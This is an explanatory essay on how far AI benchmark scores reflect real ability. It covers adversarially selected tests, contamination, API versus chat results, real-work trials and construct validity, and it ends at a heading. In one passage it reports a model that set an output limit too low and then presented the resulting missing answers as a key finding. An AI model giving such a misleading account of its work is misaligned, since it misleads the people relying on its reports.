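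Real models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if the models were accurate or related. This finding doesn't measure how often models fail the same questions, which is what B's score depends on, but models that give the same wrong answers probably fail many of the same questions too.

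### People who try to fool a model

The best-known early test of this kind is *Adversarial NLI*. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write statements that a model would misjudge. The writers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked that the writer's answer was right.

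In one passage, a crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto a rugby field. The statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name is correct, but the model chose "neither".

The test sets contain only confirmed errors like this one. BERT-Large, the target in the first round, scored 0.0% on that round's test, although it scored 91.3% on SNLI, an ordinary test of the same task. In the next two rounds, writers faced a stronger model, RoBERTa, in a version chosen at random from several. A question that fooled one version might not fool another, so RoBERTa could score above zero, but it still scored only about 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

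In the first round of the same project, 18.3% of all the statements people wrote fooled BERT and passed the check. In the next two rounds, which used RoBERTa, the figures were 8.1% and 8.6%. These percentages are more informative because they include failed attempts, and so measure how easily people could fool each model, although the passages and the number of tries also changed between rounds. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, suggest competitions that compare systems by how hard it is to find valid questions each one gets wrong.

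### A program that removes easy questions

Researchers can also apply adversarial selection to existing questions, often to remove accidental clues. On SNLI, for example, a RoBERTa model that saw the statements but not the passages still got 72.0% right, so the wording of the statements must have revealed many of the answers.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a program called AFLite that looks for such questions automatically:

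1. Train a model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the answers from those numbers, each on a different random part of the questions.
3. Give each question a score, which is the share of classifiers that got it right without having trained on it.
4. Remove the questions with the highest scores and repeat, until few predictable questions remain or the set reaches a minimum size.

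On the filtered version of SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, while people's fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues took this as a sign that the original scores had overstated what models could do. The accuracy of the model that saw only the statements fell to 48.5%, so the filter removed many of the clues.

A question can be predictable because it contains a clue or because it is easy, and AFLite removes both kinds. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy questions, which would help explain why people did worse too. We therefore can't infer from the 30-point drop how much of RoBERTa's original score came from clues.

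Filtering questions against one model may also leave clues that a better model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice legal questions, filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 could get only 20.4% right when shown the answer options without the question. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same set right from the options alone.

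### Why a low score says so little

In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman argues that tests built from questions a model gets wrong can't measure how good a model is or which of two models is better. If a model makes any mistakes, a tester can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their ability, because the tester chose questions that the first model got wrong.

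The same method would work on people. Many questions about language have more than one defensible answer. Bowman and Dahl, for example, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. Even a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority, and if a tester kept only those questions, that reader would score zero despite understanding English.

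Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as a measure of ability. That seems right for low scores by the target model and its relatives, but too strong for high scores by other models. If a new model correctly answered 95% of the questions A got wrong, it would have shown that it could handle them, but we still wouldn't know how it would do on the 9,500 that A got right. Bowman and Dahl warn that adversarial selection can remove whole skills from a test because the target model already has them.

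Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, by collecting questions from experts and rejecting any that leading models could answer. They reported that leading models scored poorly, and took this as evidence of a large gap between models and experts. The gap may well have been real, but the selection guaranteed low scores for the models used to reject questions. It doesn't lower the scores of later models, except where they make the same errors as their predecessors.

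Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also raises the proportion with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 50 of the original 10,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key, and A answers all 50 correctly. A's answers don't match the key, so all 50 end up among the 500. They make up 10% of the new test, up from 0.5% of the original questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%.

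*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Selecting questions that models got wrong may have contributed, but very hard questions are also hard to check. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited cases that six physics benchmarks had counted as failures and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks.

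### Changing the model that does the filtering

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial selection only makes tests harder, in which case the choice of filtering model would affect every model's scores but not the order of the models. They used 18 models and four datasets, two on natural language inference and two on common sense. They filtered the datasets with AFLite, using each model in turn as its basis, then tested all 18 models on the questions that remained.

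Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all models. On one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. The ranking of the models also depended on which model did the filtering. Stronger models still tended to score higher on the common-sense datasets, but strong filters badly scrambled the ranking on the inference datasets.

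Models did especially badly on questions filtered with their own base model. Nearly all dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the unstable rankings. The filter may make the test unreliable for comparing models, or it may leave questions so hard that all the models are close to guessing and a few lucky answers can change the order. Scores on the filtered inference datasets were close together, between about 35% and 45%, which fits the second explanation. But luck alone would have moved some of the middling models up when they were tested on questions filtered using those same models, so it can't fully explain the rankings.

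The filters also tended to keep questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each inference question, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Comparisons between models therefore came to depend on the most debatable answers.

All 18 models were small by current standards, and none was a chatbot. Builders of newer benchmarks often use a panel of models instead of one, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why with an example. Four models vote, and a question stays in the test if fewer than two of them get it right. When exactly one of the other three gets a question right, the question stays only if the fourth model gets it wrong. A model's vote can therefore remove questions it got right but never questions it got wrong.

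The effect on rankings was limited on a real benchmark. MMLU-Pro includes questions from an older test, MMLU, that remained after a panel of models voted on them. On those questions, the order of models changed mainly among those that scored close to chance and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family had half of the panel's votes. Li did not establish that any model on the panel changed places with a model unrelated to the panel.

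### Old failures and hostile tests as evidence about current models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns that researchers who cite results like these can make the best current systems sound much less capable than they are. He calls this *underclaiming*. It can happen when researchers present the failures of old models, or scores on tests designed to defeat a model, as limits of the technology.

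One of his examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test, which fooled the models but not people. The best model's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100, but by 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages. In 2020, an award-winning paper still cited the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other widely cited papers made similar statements.

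A 2020 paper cited Adversarial NLI to support the claim that language models ignore negation. But the benchmark's test sets consist of questions that people found by looking for a model's errors, so they could contain hundreds of errors about negation even if the model usually handled negation correctly.

Bowman thinks researchers understate what models can do because they are trying to counter hype, and that this can backfire. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may ignore their warnings about the harm it does. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

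In a comment on Bowman's draft, nostalgebraist agreed with the criticisms but not with the explanation that researchers understate what existing methods can do in order to fight hype. nostalgebraist argued that academics do this in many fields, including those with no hype to resist, because they want their own method to look like a large improvement and the problem it solves to look real and unsolved. They are also careless about citations. One of the papers Bowman criticised had cited Jia and Liang to describe a weakness that its own new system was meant to fix, which suggests that fighting hype was not the motive.

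Bowman replied that an earlier draft had given much the same explanation. He had chosen the explanation about hype partly because it was kinder to the researchers he was criticising, who might otherwise stop reading, though he conceded that it was a little too kind. He added that a growing share of research analyses existing models instead of proposing new ones, so the wish to promote a new method explains less of it. Neither had data on researchers' motives, but nostalgebraist's explanation better fits the papers that introduce new methods.

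### What these tests are good for

Bowman objects to using these sets as benchmarks but sees value in them for other purposes. They are an efficient way to find weaknesses, since a random sample might contain few failures. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) sorted examples from Adversarial NLI by the kind of reasoning they needed, to find out which kinds were hardest for models.

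Questions that models get wrong can also be useful training data. When Nie and colleagues replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training examples with the same number of adversarial ones, its accuracy on new first-round questions rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its scores on the ordinary tests hardly changed. However, Phang and colleagues cite studies in which training on adversarial data helped with other adversarial tests but hurt performance on unfamiliar material.

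Adversarial tests matter most when someone will be looking for the worst case in real use. Suppose a safety filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get around it. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The filter's average success rate would satisfy most users, but the people defending the system need to know which attempts get through. Adversarial tests also matter when a rare event could do serious damage, even if nobody causes it deliberately.

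Testers can estimate how often a system fails in a particular kind of use by testing it on a representative sample of that use. If they draw 10,000 requests at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An adversarial search can show that a failure exists, and one confirmed example is enough. Finding none doesn't establish a failure rate, because a more skilful search might have found one.

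A tester can sometimes work out a model's accuracy on ordinary questions from its results on a deliberately hard test. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) shows how to do this by measuring accuracy at each level of difficulty. For example, a model that gets 98% of easy questions and 68% of hard ones right scores 83% on a test where half the questions are hard. If only a tenth of ordinary questions are hard, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%.

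This works only if the hard questions in the test are typical of hard questions in general. The questions that A got wrong aren't typical at any level of difficulty, because A scores zero on all of them.

Testers can also choose simple questions without first checking whether a model fails them. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy to explain and to solve, so that a failure by a leading model would be surprising. It tests whether models succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a prompt. A model with a 90% chance of answering a prompt correctly will almost certainly succeed at least once in four independent runs, but it has only a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. Repeated runs can therefore show whether a model always gets a question wrong or just happened to get it wrong when someone was collecting its errors.

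## When test scores overstate performance in real use

Confusing instructions, awkward formats and adversarial selection can all make a model look worse than it is, but models don't always do better when a task is realistic. Many models failed the car wash question, which was realistic, and on longer pieces of real work even leading models do worse than their test scores suggest. A test's *ecological validity* is the degree to which its results predict behaviour in real use, which is a different idea from nostalgebraist's ecological evaluation.

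### Testing models on a research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs many benchmarks, tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment planning. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

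Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it sets for its staff, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

In one task, a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Critics had accused Apple's researchers of much the same mistake. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

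*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leading models, met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work might not have helped much.

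Every task ended in failure partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping tasks that a model can do is a mild form of adversarial selection, though Epoch disclosed it.

Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A combined score can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software. Different strengths can't fully explain the November gap, though, because those two models had tied on Epoch's own work in October. Luck may have contributed, since one or two unusually good attempts can move an average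 over so few tasks by several points.

A model can also lead on one set of realistic tasks and trail on another. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

### The same questions in a chat window

Scores can also fall when the questions stay the same. Researchers usually test a model through an *API*, a programming interface that lets software send text to it directly. Most people use a website or an app, where the company adds hidden instructions and other processing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

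The researchers used a subset of 858 questions from six benchmarks of general ability, plus three other benchmarks on social bias, factual knowledge and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They submitted each question five times through each route, always in a fresh chat. They submitted it to both routes within seconds so that an update to the model couldn't affect only one of them. They switched off memory and web search, but Gemini had no setting to turn off search, so they told it not to search.

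All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the chat window, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Results were also slightly less consistent in the chat window, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

Some individual differences were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on the sycophancy test, which presents a personal dispute and then a version with the roles reversed, to see whether the model takes the user's side both times. In two cases, the better of two models from the same company depended on the route:

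| Benchmark | Model | API | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Working out what a word refers to | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Working out what a word refers to | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Large leads were more likely than small ones to persist when the route changed. On the factual test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the rankings from the two routes had a correlation of 0.96. On MMLU, where every model scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. A one-point lead on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of which chatbot will do better.

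Wang and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the gap. When they added publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the differences in accuracy hardly shrank. Changing the randomness or the amount of reasoning didn't reproduce the gap either. They couldn't confirm that each company ran the same version of a model in its chatbot and its API, so different models may explain part of the gap.

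The chat window in this study had memory and search switched off, so it wasn't quite what people use. A chatbot that can look things up might well beat its API score on factual questions.

### Textbook logic and everyday inference

Training that makes a model good at mathematics and formal logic doesn't necessarily make it good at the inferences people draw in conversation. In October 2026, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared the two on 200 short arguments. There were ten patterns of inference with 20 examples of each, and models had to say whether the conclusion followed. Everyday judgement and textbook logic agree on some of the patterns and disagree on others:

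| Argument | Everyday judgement | Textbook logic |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Accept | Accept |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Reject | Accept |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Accept | Reject |
| It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | Reject | Reject |

The argument about lying is valid in textbook logic because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. People reject it because an obligation to do one thing or another normally means that doing either is enough. In the cake example, the textbook reading is only that you may have at least one of the two, but people understand it to mean that they may choose either.

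The four reasoning models, all open-weight, were nearly perfect where textbook logic and everyday judgement agreed, but did much worse by the everyday standard where the two differed. For example, given that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, they almost always accepted that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Textbook logic allows this because it counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false. Models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement when told to reason step by step, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model.

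Some of these answers are mistakes only on one reading of the question. A logic teacher who asked whether the blue-car conclusion followed would expect the answer yes. Ozeki and colleagues therefore added an instruction to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense. All the models moved towards everyday judgement, but the two gpt-oss models still gave the textbook-logic answer about as often as the everyday one. Those remaining textbook answers are better evidence of a real weakness, because the instruction left little doubt about which standard to apply. An instruction to follow formal logic worked far more reliably.

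Everyday judgement isn't always the better guide either. When a notice says that visitors may use the side door, most people infer that they may also choose not to. That inference is wrong if the front door is locked, and a lawyer reading a contract shouldn't rely on one like it. The strange rule about "if" sentences is also useful, because a program that checks whether every overdue invoice has had a reminder should report success when there are no overdue invoices.

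A good assistant needs to recognise which standard a situation calls for. When Ozeki and colleagues asked models to decide whether an argument was formally valid and then judge its acceptability on that basis, the models still tended to show their usual bias. But the experiment doesn't show how often that bias causes errors in real conversations, because questions like those about imaginary blue cars are not ones that many people ask a chatbot.

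### Questions seen in training

A test score can overstate a model's ability when the questions were in its training data, as with the riddles that models had memorised. Researchers call this *contamination*. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for contamination on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

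Reddy M and Karmakar first searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8%, the results contained much of the question's wording together with the right answer. They estimate that this exposure added about four points to scores. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying typical accuracy (0.74) by the share of exposed questions (0.138) and a fixed factor of 0.4 to get about 0.04.

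A second experiment reworded 100 other questions. In one version, the question described a person or thing indirectly instead of naming it, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B but did not fall for GPT-4o, which may have had an advantage because it wrote the new versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something probably went wrong in collecting or marking its answers.

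Indirect wording can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen it, because the reader first has to work out what it describes. Reddy M and Karmakar could have checked for this by rewording new questions in the same way. If scores on the new questions fell just as far, familiarity would not explain the drop.

In the third experiment, they hid either a word of the question or one of the wrong options, and asked the models to restore it. On this evidence, they counted 72.5% of the questions as contaminated. That figure is surely too high, since a good reader can often guess a missing word. Guessing is harder to credit when the models restored a hidden wrong option word for word, as they did 14.2% of the time, although some wrong options are guessable too. Together, the experiments make it likely that the models had seen some of the test, but they don't establish how much this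 raised their scores.

New material allows a cleaner comparison. Epoch's researchers had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that came out nearly a decade ago, and its sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the old game's hardest setting and 35% at the new game's. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the new game's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Still, the model could evidently play the new game well without years of published advice.

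### What a test leaves out of a job

The cluttered chart and the badly planned experiment, which contamination doesn't explain, have more to do with how benchmarks differ from work. Benchmark questions have to be easy to grade consistently, which favours short, self-contained problems with definite answers.

Even the message about the tiler and the painter, the first example of a naturalistic task, contained every fact needed to answer it. An assistant managing the renovation would have to find the plumber's message among dozens of others and realise that it affected the painter, perhaps before anyone asked. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test with this sort of difficulty, in which projects come with thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met all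 the criteria on 3% of the tasks, and no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

A model can usually meet each requirement of a job and still rarely meet all of them. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, that falls to 1%. A model can therefore score fairly well on a benchmark that gives credit for each requirement, even if a client would nearly always send its work back.

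The Remote Labor Index avoids this by testing whether a client would accept the finished work. It uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best system managed 2.5% when the index began.

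Even these projects come with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but warned that the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole occupation.

Much of the work in a job is finding out what somebody wants. In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about it. The article looked fine at first, but the style and some of the facts were off, and the researcher would rather have started again than fixed it. Someone who knows what makes an article publishable may not be able to explain all of it in a prompt, but a new colleague learns the rest over months.

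Leaving out context can make a test unfair as well as realistic. Epoch gave its models roughly what a new employee would know, but a new employee can ask colleagues questions. If a model fails because nobody would answer its questions, the result is weak evidence of how it would do in an office where colleagues would answer them.

### Measuring what people achieve

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that researchers should stop judging generative AI mainly by the quality of its output and measure whether people get more done. They define *utility* as a change in what a person can achieve:

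utility = capability after using the system − capability before

The "before" can mean what the person could do before ever using the system, or what they can do now without it. For example, a student might solve 60% of a set of problems alone at the start of term. At the end of term, she solves 90% of similar problems with an AI system and 55% without it. The system adds 35 points while she is using it, but her own ability has dropped by five points.

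They base their argument on 28 cases where good measurements accompanied poor results. In one, a hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in internal checks, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. That system made predictions from patient data and didn't generate text, so it is questionable evidence against generative AI. The 28 cases also can't show how common such failures are, because a collection made up only of failures can't show a failure rate, just as a test made of a model's errors can't show its error rate.

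The proposal doesn't depend on the cases, but it is difficult to carry out. The student might have got worse over the term for reasons unrelated to AI, so a researcher needs a comparison group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that had one. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

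The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helped relative to using no AI. It also involved a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work that suits AI best. Unlike Epoch's test, it does measure what happens when a person can steer and correct the model.

### When scores are too low and when they are too high

A test tends to understate performance in use when it demands something that the use doesn't, and to overstate it when it supplies something that the user won't. The same feature of a test can work in either direction:

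| Feature of the test | Score too low for the use | Score too high for the use |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Unclear, or in an odd format that no user would need | More precise than a real request |
| Information | Leaves out a fact that a real situation would make obvious | Gathers every relevant fact in one place |
| Questions | Chosen because models fail them | Published before the model's training |
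| Grading | Rejects a sound answer over its form | Gives credit for parts of work that nobody would accept |
| Help | Bans tools or corrections that users would have | Allows tools or settings that users lack |

The same test can both overstate and understate performance in real use. The Remote Labor Index gives models a clearer brief than many clients would, which raises their scores. But it also requires work as finished as a professional's, when a client might be happy to complete a rough draft. Whether its 15.8% score overstates or understates performance depends on whether the client wants to hand over the project or get help with it.

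## What a benchmark score can support

If a model gets 38% of 400 questions right on a test meant to measure deduction, anyone can check that score by running the test again. Concluding that the model is bad at deduction also requires evidence that the questions measured deduction, because nobody can observe that ability directly. Psychologists have the same problem with qualities such as openness to experience, which they can't measure as directly as height. They call such a quality a *construct*. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the construct it is said to measure.

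Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea for psychological tests in 1955, and psychologists now use several kinds of evidence to judge it. A benchmark of deductive reasoning might have 400 questions. Each one states a few rules about things called P, Q and R, and the model has to pick which of four conclusions must be true and answer in a fixed data format.

*Content validity* means that the questions cover the whole ability. If 380 of the 400 questions are about putting things in order, a high score is evidence about ordering, but not about rules that contain "some" or "unless".

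*Convergent validity* means that models that do well on this benchmark also do well on other tests of deduction. *Discriminant validity* means that the benchmark's scores correlate less with tests of other things. If its scores correlate at 0.8 with both another deduction test and a history quiz, the benchmark may only be measuring whatever makes models good at tests in general. Two tests can also agree just because they share a format, so Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure several traits by several methods.

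A benchmark has *criterion validity* if its scores predict an outcome people care about, such as how often a model finds real contradictions in tenancy agreements. The scores can predict this without measuring deduction. If success on both the benchmark and the agreements depends on careful reading, the scores will still help a law firm choose a model.

### How benchmark builders justify their tests

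Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks meet such standards. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept 445, recording how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it measured. These are some of the results:

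| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Chose questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Required a structured answer format for at least some questions | 21.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
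| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review left out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, and it stops at 2024.

The shortage of statistics matters when scores are close. If a model gets half of 400 questions right, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a three-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

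Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define what they are measuring, measure only that, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. To measure only the intended ability, they suggest separately testing any other skills the benchmark requires. For example, if answers must follow a strict format, testers should check whether the model can produce it and allow retries.

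Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, as their worked example. Its creators said that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but didn't measure how much each contributes. The problems also require arithmetic, though a test builder could remove that requirement by letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 and having the scoring program calculate the result. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning. A GSM8K score can support a claim about school maths much better than a claim about logical reasoning.

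### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Convergent and discriminant validity concern patterns across many tests. Ryan Kearns, one of the review's authors, explains in his Oxford master's thesis how psychologists turn these patterns into a mathematical model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the starting point is the *latent factor model*, where "latent" means that nobody observes the ability directly. With one ability, it is:

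score = loading × ability + error specific to the test

The *loading* is how strongly the test reflects the ability. The error covers everything peculiar to that test, such as confusing wording. For many tests and several abilities, the same model is written

**x** = **Lf** + **e**

where **x** lists a language model's scores, **f** its abilities, **L** the loadings and **e** the errors. Researchers estimate the loadings from the scores of many language models. If a benchmark measures deduction, it should have a high loading on the same factor as other deduction tests, and the history quiz should have a lower one.

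Suppose two deduction tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor, with all variables standardized. The factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the first test's scores, and the other 36% is error. If the two tests' errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Unlike the three-factor formula for a single score, this factor model explains differences between language models, so it needs results from many of them.

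Kearns applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The ordinary version of the method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argued that it was a proxy for size rather than a general ability.

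His alternative included each model's size as a cause of its abilities and related ability to score with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since scores can't rise above 100% or stay far below the level of guessing. This produced two large factors instead of one dominant factor. They accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variation, and a smaller third factor accounted for 14%.

The curve seems to have caused this split. When Kearns used the curve but left out size, he got almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The new factors still rose with size. Even if size did explain a general factor, the ability could still be real. Older children know more words and do harder sums than younger ones, but that doesn't make vocabulary and arithmetic mere stand-ins for age.

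Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They did better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.637). The thesis gives stronger reason to be cautious about counting abilities, because changing the assumed shape of the curve split one large factor into two.

Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the way people do. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the available models change quickly. A factor found in one year's models may therefore not appear in the next year's.

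### A strong correlation and a misleading failure

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor when they analysed the scores of a different set of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

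*NeuroCognition* is a benchmark based on three psychological tests. In the first, the model fills in the missing cell of a grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. In the third, it sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning.

Across ten models, average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The correlation also varied by test, and for the picture version of the grid puzzles it was close to zero (0.09).

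Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show what an individual model's failure means. Suppose that five models would score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on a fair test, but an awkward answer format takes 30 points off each, leaving 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because a correlation depends on how the models' scores differ from one another, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change those differences.

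An awkward format can raise a correlation. If models with more of the ability also handle the format better, as Hu and Frank's results suggest, the format will spread their scores further apart without changing their order.

GPT-5's results on the box-searching test show that one low score can be misleading. It scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.989 when it also had a description in words. Haznitrama and colleagues say that the description added no information but made the existing information easier to reason about. They conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have. But GPT-5 had to do the same search in both versions, so trouble reading the picture seems a likelier cause of its lower score.

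Haznitrama and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of failure. They counted choosing a box that doesn't exist as a failure of a basic skill, and reopening an empty box as a failure of the ability under test. This helps, but a model might also reopen an empty box because it misread the picture. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because it changes what the model has to read and keeps the search the same.

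### Rating what each question demands

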